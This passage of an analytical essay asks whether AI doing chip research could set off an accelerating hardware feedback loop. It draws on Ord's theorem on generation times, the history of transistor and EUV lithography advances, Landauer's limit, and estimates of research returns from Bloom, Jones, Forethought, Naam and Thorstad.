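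The fixed six months in the table prevent a singularity, and the philosopher Toby Ord has proved a general result about such cases. The models of Solomonoff and Moravec are continuous, so even the smallest gain speeds up research immediately. Real feedback loops go in steps, because a new chip can't speed up research until a factory has made it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) compares this to a microphone near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap.

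Ord calls the time that a loop takes to go round once its generation time. His theorem says that capability grows without limit in a finite time if, and only if, two things are true:

- The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains in capability from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of generations can finish before any given date. Each generation adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is still finite on that date. If the times add up to a finite total, infinitely many generations finish within it, and if their combined gains have no limit, capability passes every level by then.

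A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Generation times of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if capability rises a millionfold in every round. Generation times of 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to two years, so there is a singularity even if each round adds only the same small amount of capability. The version of the doubling example in which everything speeds up meets both conditions, while the version with six fixed months fails the first.

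Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He estimates that an AI could redesign the program around a model in seconds, but that better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) takes months. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest circuits on today's chips, could take decades. The very short loops improve only a small part of an AI system, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon unless the rest of the system also changes.

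Growth can still be very fast, because the gain per round can increase even when the generation time does not fall. Suppose that each round takes six months, and that the first round doubles performance, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. After two years, performance has risen about 33,000-fold. It is still finite on every date, so this isn't a singularity, but that distinction would matter little to the people living through it. The table does not cover this case because every round in it brings exactly one doubling.

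Ord considers a less extreme course plausible, in which each round multiplies capability by the same factor. As AI takes over the research, each round takes less time, so growth accelerates. Once the rounds can get no shorter, growth settles at a steady exponential rate, far faster than under human researchers, and later levels off as the technology approaches its limits. He adds that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would fit a decade of progress into each year. That would be an intelligence explosion by any reasonable standard, so showing that infinite growth is impossible does not rule one out.

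Early measurements would not be enough to tell which kind of growth was under way. If some measure of AI capability rose by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, many economic models would imply a singularity. Ord shows that if this pattern continued, capability would grow faster than exponentially but remain finite on every date. Whether there is a singularity depends on the whole future course of the loop, including how far the generation time can still fall.

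### An AI that can already do the work

All these models begin with AI that can do the work of chip researchers. Chalmers supposes that human-level AI is designing the processors. Yudkowsky imagines copies of human engineers running on the chips. In his version of the doubling example, Ord assumes that AI can supply the labour that keeps Moore's law going. Solomonoff starts his equations only when $100 million buys ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain. He expected that researchers would first need a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take one to 50 years.

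The assumption is less obvious in Moravec's model, where computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed, however slow they are. This treats a computer from 1999 as a very slow researcher, but such a computer could not do research at all, and running the same software on a chip a million times as fast would not have changed that.

So a person can accept all the mathematics and still make the sequencing objection, which is only that an AI might not be able to take the researcher's place in the equations until it is so capable that faster chips no longer matter.

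AI does not have to do all of the chip research to speed it up. By Amdahl's law, if an AI could almost instantly do the work that now takes 90% of the research time, and people did the rest at their usual pace, chip progress could be up to ten times as fast. The remaining 10% could include all the new physics. This assumes that people can finish their part in the usual time. If they were stuck on a discovery that nobody knew how to make, doing everything else faster would not get them past it.

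Solomonoff saw that his own argument depended on such discoveries. The price of computing had kept falling, he wrote, only because of "radically new technologies": vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, then large-scale integration, which put thousands of transistors on one chip. In 1985 he saw enough new technologies coming to improve computing by several more orders of magnitude. Beyond that, he said, people had only faith based on past performance.

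## Do denser transistors need new physics?

When Solomonoff wrote in 1985, a leading processor held a few hundred thousand transistors. Today's largest AI chips hold more than a hundred billion. Engineers achieved this increase by changing the transistor's materials, its shape and the light used to print it. Premise 3 depends on whether such changes count as new physics.

"New physics" can mean three things. The strictest sense is a new fundamental law, as quantum mechanics was in the 1920s. A looser sense is a known effect or material used in a chip for the first time. The loosest is a new manufacturing process, including one that gives the transistor a new shape.

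The usual transistor has a silicon channel between two terminals, the source and the drain. A third terminal, the gate, lies over the channel, and a thin insulating layer separates them. A voltage on the gate draws electrons into the channel so that current flows, and removing the voltage should stop it. For decades engineers mostly just shrank this design. If every length falls to 0.7 of its old value, the area falls to 0.49, so density roughly doubles. *The High-k Solution*, by four Intel engineers (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), puts the smallest dimensions at about 10 micrometres in the late 1960s and under 50 nanometres in 2007, which is more than 200 times smaller.

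### Strain, insulation and fins

By the 1990s chipmakers could see that shrinking transistors would soon stop making them faster on its own. One remedy was to strain the silicon, stretching or squeezing the spacing between its atoms by about 1% so that current flows more easily. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Usage of strained silicon for high-speed transistors* dates research on this to about 1992.

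Intel discovered the benefit of strained silicon by accident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Speed of Chips Accelerates With Unwitting Discovery* (2004), its engineers were adding silicon germanium to transistors to lower their electrical resistance. They expected a gain of about 10% and measured up to 30%. About 40 people worked on explaining the difference, and the team spent a year retracing its steps. The silicon germanium was straining the silicon beside it. IBM had been publishing papers on strain for more than a decade, and the team's leader, Bohr, writes in *The Invention of Uniaxial Strained Silicon Transistors at Intel* that the general effects had been known for decades. The industry lacked a practical way to build strain into a chip. Intel committed to its method in 2001 and shipped products in 2003. Strain kept smaller transistors fast, though it didn't raise density by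 itself.

The next problem was the insulation under the gate. By 2003 it was 1.2 nanometres thick, about five atoms, and electrons were leaking through it by quantum tunnelling, which physicists had understood since the late 1920s. An electron behaves partly like a wave, and if the wave is wider than the barrier, the electron sometimes appears on the other side. The leak, which had grown about a hundredfold in two years, drained batteries and heated the chips.

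The solution follows from the formula for capacitance, which determines how strongly the gate controls the channel:

C = kε₀A/d

Here A is the area of the gate, d is the thickness of the insulation, ε₀ is a constant of nature, and k measures how strongly the material responds to an electric field. Silicon dioxide, the traditional insulation, has a k of about 4. A material with a k of 20 could be five times as thick, 6 nanometres instead of 1.2, and give the gate the same control with far fewer electrons tunnelling through.

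Chipmakers began looking for such a "high-k" material in the mid-1990s. Bohr and colleagues tried compounds of aluminium, titanium, tantalum, hafnium, zirconium and lanthanum, but for two years all of them worked badly because electric charge got stuck in tiny gaps. Depositing the material one layer of atoms at a time fixed this, but the new transistors were still slow because vibrations in the insulation deflected passing electrons. Computer simulations suggested that a metal gate would screen out the vibrations, and experiments confirmed it. Intel had working transistors in 2003 and began production in 2007. Intel's *High-k and Metal Gate Transistor Research* reports that leakage fell more than 25-fold in one of the two types of transistor and more than 1,000-fold in the other.

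Of all the recent advances, this one fits premise 3 best. It required new materials and a good deal of physics, and Bohr and colleagues write that such problems take engineers into "realms until recently occupied only by physicists". But the engineers were applying physics already in the textbooks.

Very small transistors also leaked in another way: current kept flowing from source to drain after the gate had switched off. Chipmakers compensated with higher voltages. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011), Chenming Hu of the University of California, Berkeley, says that the 45-nanometre generation ran at 0.9 volts when the earlier trend implied 0.45. Power rises with the square of the voltage, so these chips used four times as much power as they would have at the lower voltage. Hu helped to invent the fin-shaped transistor, or FinFET, which raises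 the channel into a thin ridge and wraps the gate around three sides of it. He compares stopping the current this way to pinching a garden hose between two fingers instead of pressing it into a soggy lawn.

In 1996 the US defence research agency DARPA asked for ideas for transistors smaller than 25 nanometres, when most of the industry doubted that transistors could shrink below 100. Hu and two colleagues agreed on their answer in a meeting of perhaps five minutes, because he and his students had already been working on the problem. Their team reported a working device in 1999. People in the industry soon asked Hu how long it would take to reach production, and he guessed about ten years. Intel announced its version in 2011.

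### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. Shorter wavelengths print finer details. The industry was using light of 436 nanometres in 1984 and later moved to 365 and then 193. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses 13.5 nanometres, which is close to X-rays. Air and glass absorb this light, so the process has to take place in a vacuum, with mirrors instead of lenses.

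Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*, a history published by ASML, traces the mirrors to Russian research in the 1970s. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita, of the Japanese telephone company NTT, reported the first images made with extreme ultraviolet light, which resolved details of about 4 micrometres. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, writes that the audience hardly believed him. Also in 1986, Bell Laboratories proposed a similar project to the US government, whose reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need details as small as 0.1 micrometres. By 1990, according to *EUV Lithography*, a team at AT&T had resolved details of 50 nanometres, about 80 times finer than Kinoshita's.

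Researchers had shown that the principle of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography worked almost thirty years before anyone sold a chip made with it. Most of the remaining work was engineering, and it was expensive. Intel put $200 million into EUV in 1992, and in 1997 a group of companies led by Intel committed another $250 million to research at US national laboratories. The companies hoped to have a machine ready for factories in 2004. An industry task force ranked EUV only fourth among the possible successors to existing lithography.

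By the mid-2000s EUV light was still too weak, the masks that carry the circuit pattern still had defects, and the mirrors did not last long enough. In 2005 a keynote speaker predicted that no one would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV. The last major obstacle was the light source, in which a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, twice each, and turns them into a plasma about 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. ASML needed 250 watts of EUV light to process 125 wafers an hour. According to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited*, ASML's supplier Cymer had an unstable 30 watts in 2007 and first showed how to reach 250 in 2014. Samsung and TSMC shipped the first products made with EUV in 2019. ASML's Jos Benschop, who had once expected volume production in 2006, admitted that it was 13 years late. ASML's own research cost more than €6 billion, according to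 the company's *EUV lithography systems*.

Transistor density kept rising throughout the delay because engineers found ways to make finer patterns with the older ultraviolet machines. This took more work, so progress was slower and more expensive than it would have been with EUV. VerWey cites an ASML estimate that a chip of the 7-nanometre generation needs 34 lithography steps with the older machines and nine with EUV.

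The machines went into use before physicists had the right explanation of the light, the reverse of the order that the sequencing objection assumes. Physicists thought the light came mainly from tin ions in which a single excited electron drops back to its lowest state. In *Prominent radiative contributions from multiply-excited states in laser-produced tin plasma for nanolithography* (2020), Torretti, Sheil and colleagues calculated more than ten billion possible transitions for one of the ions alone and compared the results with measured light. In the narrow band that the mirrors reflect, the transitions that physicists had thought dominant accounted for only 19% of the plasma's opacity, which is closely tied to how much light it emits. Most of the light came from ions with several excited electrons.

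Better physics may still improve the machines. Torretti and colleagues expect their calculations to help design more powerful light sources, and *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026) comes from a US government project on next-generation EUV.

### Where density stands in 2026

The newest transistor in mass production replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, each surrounded by the gate. This gate-all-around design leaks less current than a fin, so it can be smaller. A Toshiba team demonstrated a version of it in 1988. Jacobs reports in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* that TSMC began making its first such transistors in volume at the end of 2025.

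| Advance | Early work | Volume production | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon | Research from about 1992 | 2003 | A practical use for a known effect |
| High-k metal gates | Search from the mid-1990s | 2007 | Materials new to the transistor |
| Fin-shaped transistors | Working device in 1999 | 2011 | The shape |
| EUV lithography | First images in 1986 | 2019 | The light source, mirrors and machine |
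| Gate-all-around transistors | Working device in 1988 | 2025 (at TSMC) | The shape |

None of these advances required a new fundamental law. The waits of roughly 11 to 37 years make them seem more difficult than they were, because chipmakers had no reason to adopt a harder design, such as the gate-all-around transistor in 1988, while the simpler one still worked.

Density is now rising slowly. The "2-nanometre" label on TSMC's N2 process doesn't describe the size of any part. Compared with the previous process, N2 fits about 15% more transistors into the same area on a typical chip, and up to 20% more in the parts that calculate. The next full step, A14, should enter mass production in the second half of 2028 with 23% more density in those parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026). At 23% every three years, density takes about ten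 years to double, compared with two years under Moore's law. A13, due in 2029, will shrink lengths by 3%, which saves 6% of the area.

Windsor argued in 2017 that transistor density would stop doubling below about 5 nanometres without a new form of transistor. He was right about the slowdown, but a new form of transistor has since arrived, based on a design that was almost thirty years old when he wrote, and density is still rising slowly.

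*TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露！* (大原, July 2026) describes TSMC's work on the next design on the roadmap, the CFET, which stacks one of the two types of transistor on top of the other. TSMC has built a working memory cell from CFETs, the smallest so far, and seems to be planning to go straight to them after its 2029 processes. Printing is getting finer too. Evertiq reports that in September 2025 the memory maker SK hynix introduced a new EUV machine that can print transistors 1.7 times smaller, which would allow 2.9 times the density.

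Engineers may also replace the silicon in the channel. Sarah Constantin explained in the magazine Asterisk in 2023 that heat would make very small silicon transistors switch on and off at random, but that other materials could work at smaller sizes. She cites a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing that reported a 0.34-nanometre transistor made of graphene and molybdenum disulfide. Making hundreds of billions of them on a chip is much harder than making one in a laboratory, but engineers again lack a manufacturing process rather than the physics.

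### Faster chips without denser transistors

Premise 2 is that faster hardware needs denser transistors. Constantin's figure for the rise in hardware's peak calculating speed, 90,000-fold in twenty years, allows a rough check. If density doubled every two years, it would explain a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The remaining factor of 90 must have come from other changes, such as the switch to graphics processors. This split is approximate, and density looks more important among graphics processors alone, whose speed has doubled about every two years.

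One of the other changes is shorter numbers. AI models still work when their numbers are heavily rounded, so a chip can store each number in 8 bits instead of 32. The size of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, as the work does in long multiplication by hand. An 8-bit circuit therefore takes up about a sixteenth of the space of a 32-bit one, so many more fit on a chip even if its transistors are no smaller. From 8 bits, designers can halve the length only three more times, because a number needs at least one bit.

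Circuit design also helps. TSMC's N2U, a refinement of its current process, is 23% more energy efficient than the standard version, but its logic circuits are only 2% denser. TSMC's engineers get most of this improvement by adjusting the circuit designs and the manufacturing process to suit each other. Another process, A16, moves the wires that deliver power to the back of the wafer. VnEconomy's *TSMC sẵn sàng sản xuất chip A16 từ cuối năm nay* (2026) reports a power saving of 15–20%, and the freed space raises density by about 10% even though the transistors are no smaller.

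Memory may offer more. Asterisk's figures show that calculating speed rose 90,000-fold in twenty years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, rose only 30-fold. Even well-run training left processors idle about 40% of the time. Eliminating that idle time would make training about 1.7 times as fast on the same processors. Chipmakers already stack memory chips to widen the connection, although in 2023 the best stacked memory cost about 40 times as much per gigabyte as ordinary memory. They can also stack processors. Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P* reports that TSMC plans to stack pairs of A14 chips from 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as in its N2 stacks.

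Premise 2 is therefore false as a general rule. Density still matters, because gains from methods such as using shorter numbers can run out, and smaller transistors have made nearly every other improvement more valuable.

### Technologies that stopped improving

Some skeptics point out that other technologies improved very quickly and then ran into physical limits. Aircraft went from about 56 kilometres an hour in the Wright brothers' day to more than three times the speed of sound in the 1960s, and then stopped getting faster. Rockets developed from the German V-2 of 1942 to the Saturn V moon rocket of 1967, with no comparable leap since. Processor clock speeds, the rate at which a chip carries out successive steps, rose from 200 megahertz in 1995 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, but had reached only 5.3 gigahertz by 2022. Engineers in all these fields got vastly better computers over the same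 decades, but still didn't overcome the limits. That is a fair warning about the hardware loop, which works by giving engineers more research power.

Rockets were already close to a hard limit. The speed a rocket gains is

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

where vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. Chemical fuels can't push the exhaust much beyond 4.5 kilometres a second, and carrying more fuel helps only logarithmically. A rocket that is ten times as heavy full as empty would need a ratio of a hundred to double its speed. For aircraft, cost mattered as well as physics. Airlines could have gone on flying supersonic passengers, but too few people would pay for it, whereas AI companies will pay a great deal for faster chips.

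Clock speeds are the closest comparison, since they are part of the same technology. They stalled because voltages stopped falling as transistors shrank, so chips that switched faster would have overheated. But AI kept gaining from the extra transistors, since most of its calculations can run in parallel. The stall shows that a technology can stop improving long before it reaches a fundamental limit, because no law of nature forbids a processor from running faster than 5 gigahertz.

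### How much room is left

Heat is now the main constraint on big AI chips, so the useful measure is how many calculations a chip can do with one joule of energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out a limit in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = k_B T ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

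In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note for Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use the minimum energy needed to erase a bit to estimate how much more efficient chips can become. A calculation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one erases 8 bits, and they allow a couple more for the steps in between. At 10 erasures per calculation, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. Chips performed about 10¹³ per joule when they wrote, so efficiency could rise by a factor of about 3 million, a little over 6 orders of magnitude. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that efficiency could still rise about 200-fold within the current way of making chips, which is only about 2 of those 6 orders of magnitude.

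The larger figure is probably too generous. An ordinary multiplying circuit contains hundreds of logic gates, and most of them discard some information. If each calculation erases 1,000 bits instead of 10, the room for improvement shrinks to about 4.5 orders of magnitude. A chip running at the limit would also make constant errors, because random heat would flip its switches. But Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. Reversible computing, in which every step keeps enough information to run backwards, could in principle go below the limit, though nobody has built a competitive chip that way.

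Premise 3 is true if "new physics" means a new manufacturing process, because density has rarely risen much without one. If it means a known effect or material that is new to chips, the premise is true of some advances, including strained silicon and high-k gates, and will probably be true of more as silicon reaches its limits. If it means a new fundamental law, the premise is false of every advance since 2000, and no known law rules out improvement down to Landauer's limit.

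A 200-fold gain is between seven and eight doublings. The AI researchers in the earlier example went through ten, so they would reach the limits of current chipmaking before they finished. The objection is stronger beyond that point, because nobody knows how to manufacture chips that achieve the further few orders of magnitude that physics may permit. Those chips might need a switch that no one has invented yet. But an AI could start the hardware loop without inventing it, and would need it only to continue after the first seven doublings.

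## Does chip progress come from breakthroughs or from the amount of research?

Advances that look like breakthroughs, such as strained silicon, high-k gates and EUV lithography, each took years of work by large teams, and the industry had to keep spending more on such teams. The main reply to the sequencing objection is that this spending matters more than the breakthroughs. If so, AI can increase the amount of research done, and so start the hardware loop, by doing ordinary work such as writing simulation code, checking designs or sorting test results, long before it could find a new physical effect by itself. Discoveries are still needed, but they come sooner when more work goes into looking for them.

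On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman granted that each doubling of chip performance is harder than the last, and that physical limits will eventually make further doublings impossible. He said that what matters is how much harder each doubling gets, which economists have measured.

### Eighteen times the research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

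Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) describe the method in detail in an earlier version of the paper with the same title. They assumed that density grew by a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, compounded continuously (41% if compounded once a year), which doubles it about every two years. To measure research, they added up the budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, including firms that have since disappeared, such as Fairchild. They then divided each year's total by the average income of a college-educated American man. The result, the "effective number of researchers", is how many such people the industry could have hired with its whole research budget. It is not a headcount, as the OECD points out, because the budgets also pay for equipment and materials.

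Research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, which is just under 7% a year, or a little over four doublings. Over the same period, chip density doubled between 21 and 22 times, a roughly three-million-fold increase. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort.

Progress per researcher in the semiconductor industry fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. *A dearth of ideas* (2020), a summary from the American Economic Association, concludes that creativity in the industry seems to be slowing down. But Bloom and colleagues explain that the fall was so fast because the industry rapidly expanded its research and used up ideas at a matching rate. For each doubling of the technology, chip research got harder much more slowly than research in most other fields. Keeping up the same pace through one more doubling of density took about 15% more research.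 They estimate that for the American economy as a whole, keeping up the pace through a doubling of productivity would take roughly ten times as much research.

The 18-fold figure depends on what counts as chip research. Dividing 35% by the yearly growth in effort on each of their counts gives these ratios:

| What counts as chip research | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Doublings of density per doubling of effort |
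|---|---|---|
| Main count | 18-fold | 5.1 |
| Each firm's budget, scaled by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors | 8-fold | 7.3 |
| A broad count that gives conglomerates and memory makers half weight | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 2.6 |

The Intel row is a poor guide to the industry, because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the total in 1971 and most of the rise reflects its growth from a small firm into a large one. Even so, chip density doubled more than twice for each doubling of Intel's effort.

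Bloom and colleagues overstate the output a little, because their measure of Moore's law counts the transistors on a whole processor, and processors also got bigger. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, covered about 12 square millimetres, while its largest server chips of 2014 covered more than 600. The larger area accounts for between five and six of the doublings, so the ratio for transistor density alone is a little under 4.

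Chip firms compete fiercely and have a strong reason to cut research that makes no difference, yet they increased their research over four decades. This suggests that the research contributed to progress, but the steady rise of both research and chip density doesn't prove that one drove the other. Density might have doubled every two years on a much smaller budget.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones, one of the four authors, proposed an equation for this kind of progress in 1995. In terms of growth rates, it is:

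growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of the technology, here transistor density.
- L is research throughput.
- δ is a constant for the basic productivity of research.
- λ measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice the research brings twice the progress per year. If λ is 0.4, it brings only 32% more, because researchers repeat each other's work or have trouble coordinating.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.2, each doubling of density makes the same amount of research 13% less productive.

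For density to keep growing at a constant rate, L^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. That happens when density doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r:

r = λ/β

r is defined using cumulative research, the total done so far. When yearly research grows at a steady rate, the cumulative total eventually grows at the same rate, so the historical figures for yearly research can be used instead. Dividing 35% by 7% gives an r of about 5.

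We can infer only the ratio of λ to β from the history of chips, not either value separately. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, which makes β 0.2, but a λ of 0.75 and a β of 0.15 would fit the same history. They chose 1 partly because their measure already gives less weight to less talented recruits, because they earn less, and partly because duplication should be a smaller problem in a field that grows gradually.

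Progress accelerates when r is greater than 1, provided that AI does all the research and that chips with twice the performance supply twice as much AI labour. Each doubling of performance then doubles the research, which is enough to keep up the old pace through r more doublings. If r is above 1, that is more than the research needs, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is below 1, it comes later. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 under the same condition.)

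The doublings in Chalmers's speed explosion add up to four years, but this leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If ideas get harder to find at the rate chip ideas did from 1971 to 2014 (β = 0.2, with λ = 1), each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before instead of 50%. This would delay the explosion by only about eight months.

### What a 30% boost would do

Much weaker AI would also make a difference. Suppose that AI tools raise the throughput of chip research by 30% and then never improve again. With λ at 1, the growth rate of density rises by 30% at once, from 35% a year to about 45%. But faster progress uses up ideas faster, so the extra growth fades:

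| Time since the boost | Growth rate of density | Density compared with no boost | Lead over the old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 45% | 1.0 times | None |
| 10 years | 39% | 2.0 times | 2 years |
| 20 years | 37% | 2.8 times | 2.9 years |
| 40 years | 35% | 3.5 times | 3.6 years |
| In the long run | 35% | 3.7 times | 3.8 years |

The long-run figure is 1.3^r, which is about 3.7 when r = 5. The lead arises because AI tools bring forward a 30% increase in research that the industry, at 7% growth a year, would have reached anyway in just under four years.

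The example rests on several assumptions:

- λ and β keep the values that fit the years from 1971 to 2014.
- Without AI, research effort would have gone on growing by 7% a year.
- The boost applies to everything in the research budget. Bloom and colleagues count spending on equipment as research, so 30% more throughput means 30% more test wafers and furnace time as well as 30% more thinking.
- Improvements reach the factories no later than they used to.

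The third assumption is the most generous to AI, because AI does not supply equipment such as furnaces. If thinking makes up 60% of the research input and only that part increases by 30%, density ends up about 2.2 times its level on the old path, instead of 3.7 times.

A lower λ would delay the gains. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses a λ of about 0.4 for research labour. It takes the number from Stockfish, a chess program, which had the best data. If λ is 0.4 and r stays at 5, density still ends up at 3.7 times the old path, but after ten years it is only 1.4 times the old path instead of twice.

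For research spending, *GATE* uses a lower figure, 0.14, because extra money brings a less than proportional increase in research labour. At that value, doubling the world's hardware research budget would speed up progress by only about 10%. AI adds labour directly, so 0.4 fits the example better. *GATE* estimates that the world spends $100 billion a year on hardware research, scaled up from Intel's 2022 research budget of $17.5 billion, and allows for the true figure being up to ten times higher or lower.

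### When the loop accelerates

A lead of less than four years, built up over decades, is not an intelligence explosion. For that, better chips have to raise research throughput again and again. Suppose that throughput rises as hardware performance to the power e. If e is 1, doubling the performance of the hardware doubles the research. If e is 0.2, it adds 15%. With transistor density standing in for performance, Jones's equation becomes:

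growth rate of A ∝ A^(eλ − β)

Growth accelerates if eλ is greater than β, or equivalently if e is greater than 1/r. When r is 5, the threshold for e is 0.2, so the loop speeds up by itself if each doubling of hardware performance lets the field do over 15% more research. This is the strongest form of the reply, because a 15% gain falls far short of a great discovery.

The loop can speed up chip progress even below the threshold for a runaway. Suppose that e is 0.1, so a doubling of performance adds only 7% to throughput, and that human research effort keeps growing by 7% a year. Density growth then rises gradually from 35% a year towards 70% over several decades and levels off, so chips eventually double in density every year instead of every two years.

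Yudkowsky calls the general problem "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking power comes from using thinking power to improve minds or computers. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction in a reactor grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. In the hardware loop, the corresponding number is e × r, because one doubling of performance brings e doublings of research, and each of those supports r doublings of performance.

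The reactor also shows that crossing the threshold needn't produce an instant explosion. Fermi's k was 1.0006, and the neutrons doubled every two minutes, which was slow enough to control because about 0.6% of them came out late. If they had all come out immediately, with the same k, they would have doubled every tenth of a second. In the hardware loop, experiments and factories are likely to cause much longer delays.

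### Forethought's estimate

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a research note from Forethought, estimated the returns for chips in several steps:

1. They began with an r of about 5 for all the inputs to hardware research. Their measure of hardware was calculations per dollar rather than density.
2. They assumed that human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, and lowered the figure to 3.
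3. They doubled it to 6, because a developer with better chips can train a more capable model as well as run more copies.
4. They lowered it to 4, because the easiest ideas go first.
5. They lowered it again, by an unstated amount, because experts think current chipmaking is approaching its limits.

They concluded that r is "comfortably above 1", and estimated that once AI has automated the research, the chip technology loop has about a 65% chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself. For the chip technology and software loops together, they put the chance at about 75%. These estimates leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

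The third step raises the estimate substantially. A more capable model is a reason to expect better hardware to raise research throughput by more, so it belongs in e rather than r. Without that step, and with the same proportional cut for the easiest ideas, the figure would be 2 instead of 3, before the allowance for physical limits lowers it further. The result would probably still be above 1, but by a smaller margin. Davidson and his co-authors describe the note as rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

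### Chip firms already use their own chips

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), the science fiction writer Ramez Naam asked why the loop, if it is so powerful, hasn't run away already. Naam regards a corporation as an intelligence far greater than any human's, and his favourite example is Intel. It had tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores designing better processors, which then helped to design the next generation. The result was Moore's law, which Naam finds impressive, but the doubling time stayed about the same.

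The value of e was small because the engineers used the chips but did not run on them. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guesses that using computers ten years out of date, and so about a hundred times slower, would add only a month to each doubling. That implies an e of about 0.01, one-twentieth of the threshold. Even Jed Harris, who disputed the guess, assumed no gain for the manufacturing process, which determines density.

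AI that does research is different because better hardware directly increases the number of researchers or their speed. Chan and colleagues make a similar argument about software. They note that better chips have long powered better design tools, and say AI may differ in how much it contributes, since it takes over a growing share of the tasks people used to do.

Naam's example complicates the figure of 5. Chip progress between 1971 and 2014 already includes any help engineers got from faster chips, but the research budgets don't reflect how much better their computers became. If that help was substantial, research throughput grew by more than 7% a year and the true r is lower. For example, if e was already 0.1, the true r is about 3.3, and the threshold is 0.3 instead of 0.2. In general, AI has to add 0.2 to whatever e was before. For Yudkowsky's guess of 0.01, the correction is trivial.

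Naam also argued that each improvement would be smaller than the last. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The next improvement would be 19%, and the series would level off at twice the first AI's intelligence. The calculation is correct, but it amounts to assuming that r is ½, meaning that doubling the designer's ability brings only half a doubling in the design. Naam took the square from the difficulty of simulating molecules, not from measurements of research, and the measured r for chips is about ten times as high.

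### When ideas run out

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses the same 18-fold figure as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people catch the easy fish first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would also face diminishing returns, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in whoever is working on it. Even a slow decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of improvement.

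Jones's equation already includes the growing difficulty of research, though, as β. AI labour compounds too, and in chips it could compound faster than the difficulty. At the historical rate, a doubling of density makes research 13% less productive. If AI does the research, the same doubling could supply up to twice as many researchers. Thorstad's other examples have a much higher β than chips, so an AI that took over crop breeding, for example, would gain much less from its research.

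Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would claim that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. This is a good objection to the view that each new chip will make AI proportionally more intelligent. The reply from research throughput doesn't assume this, because a chip that is twice as good can run twice as many copies of the same AI. The copies have to be good enough to do useful research, and some of their work will be redundant, which λ accounts for.

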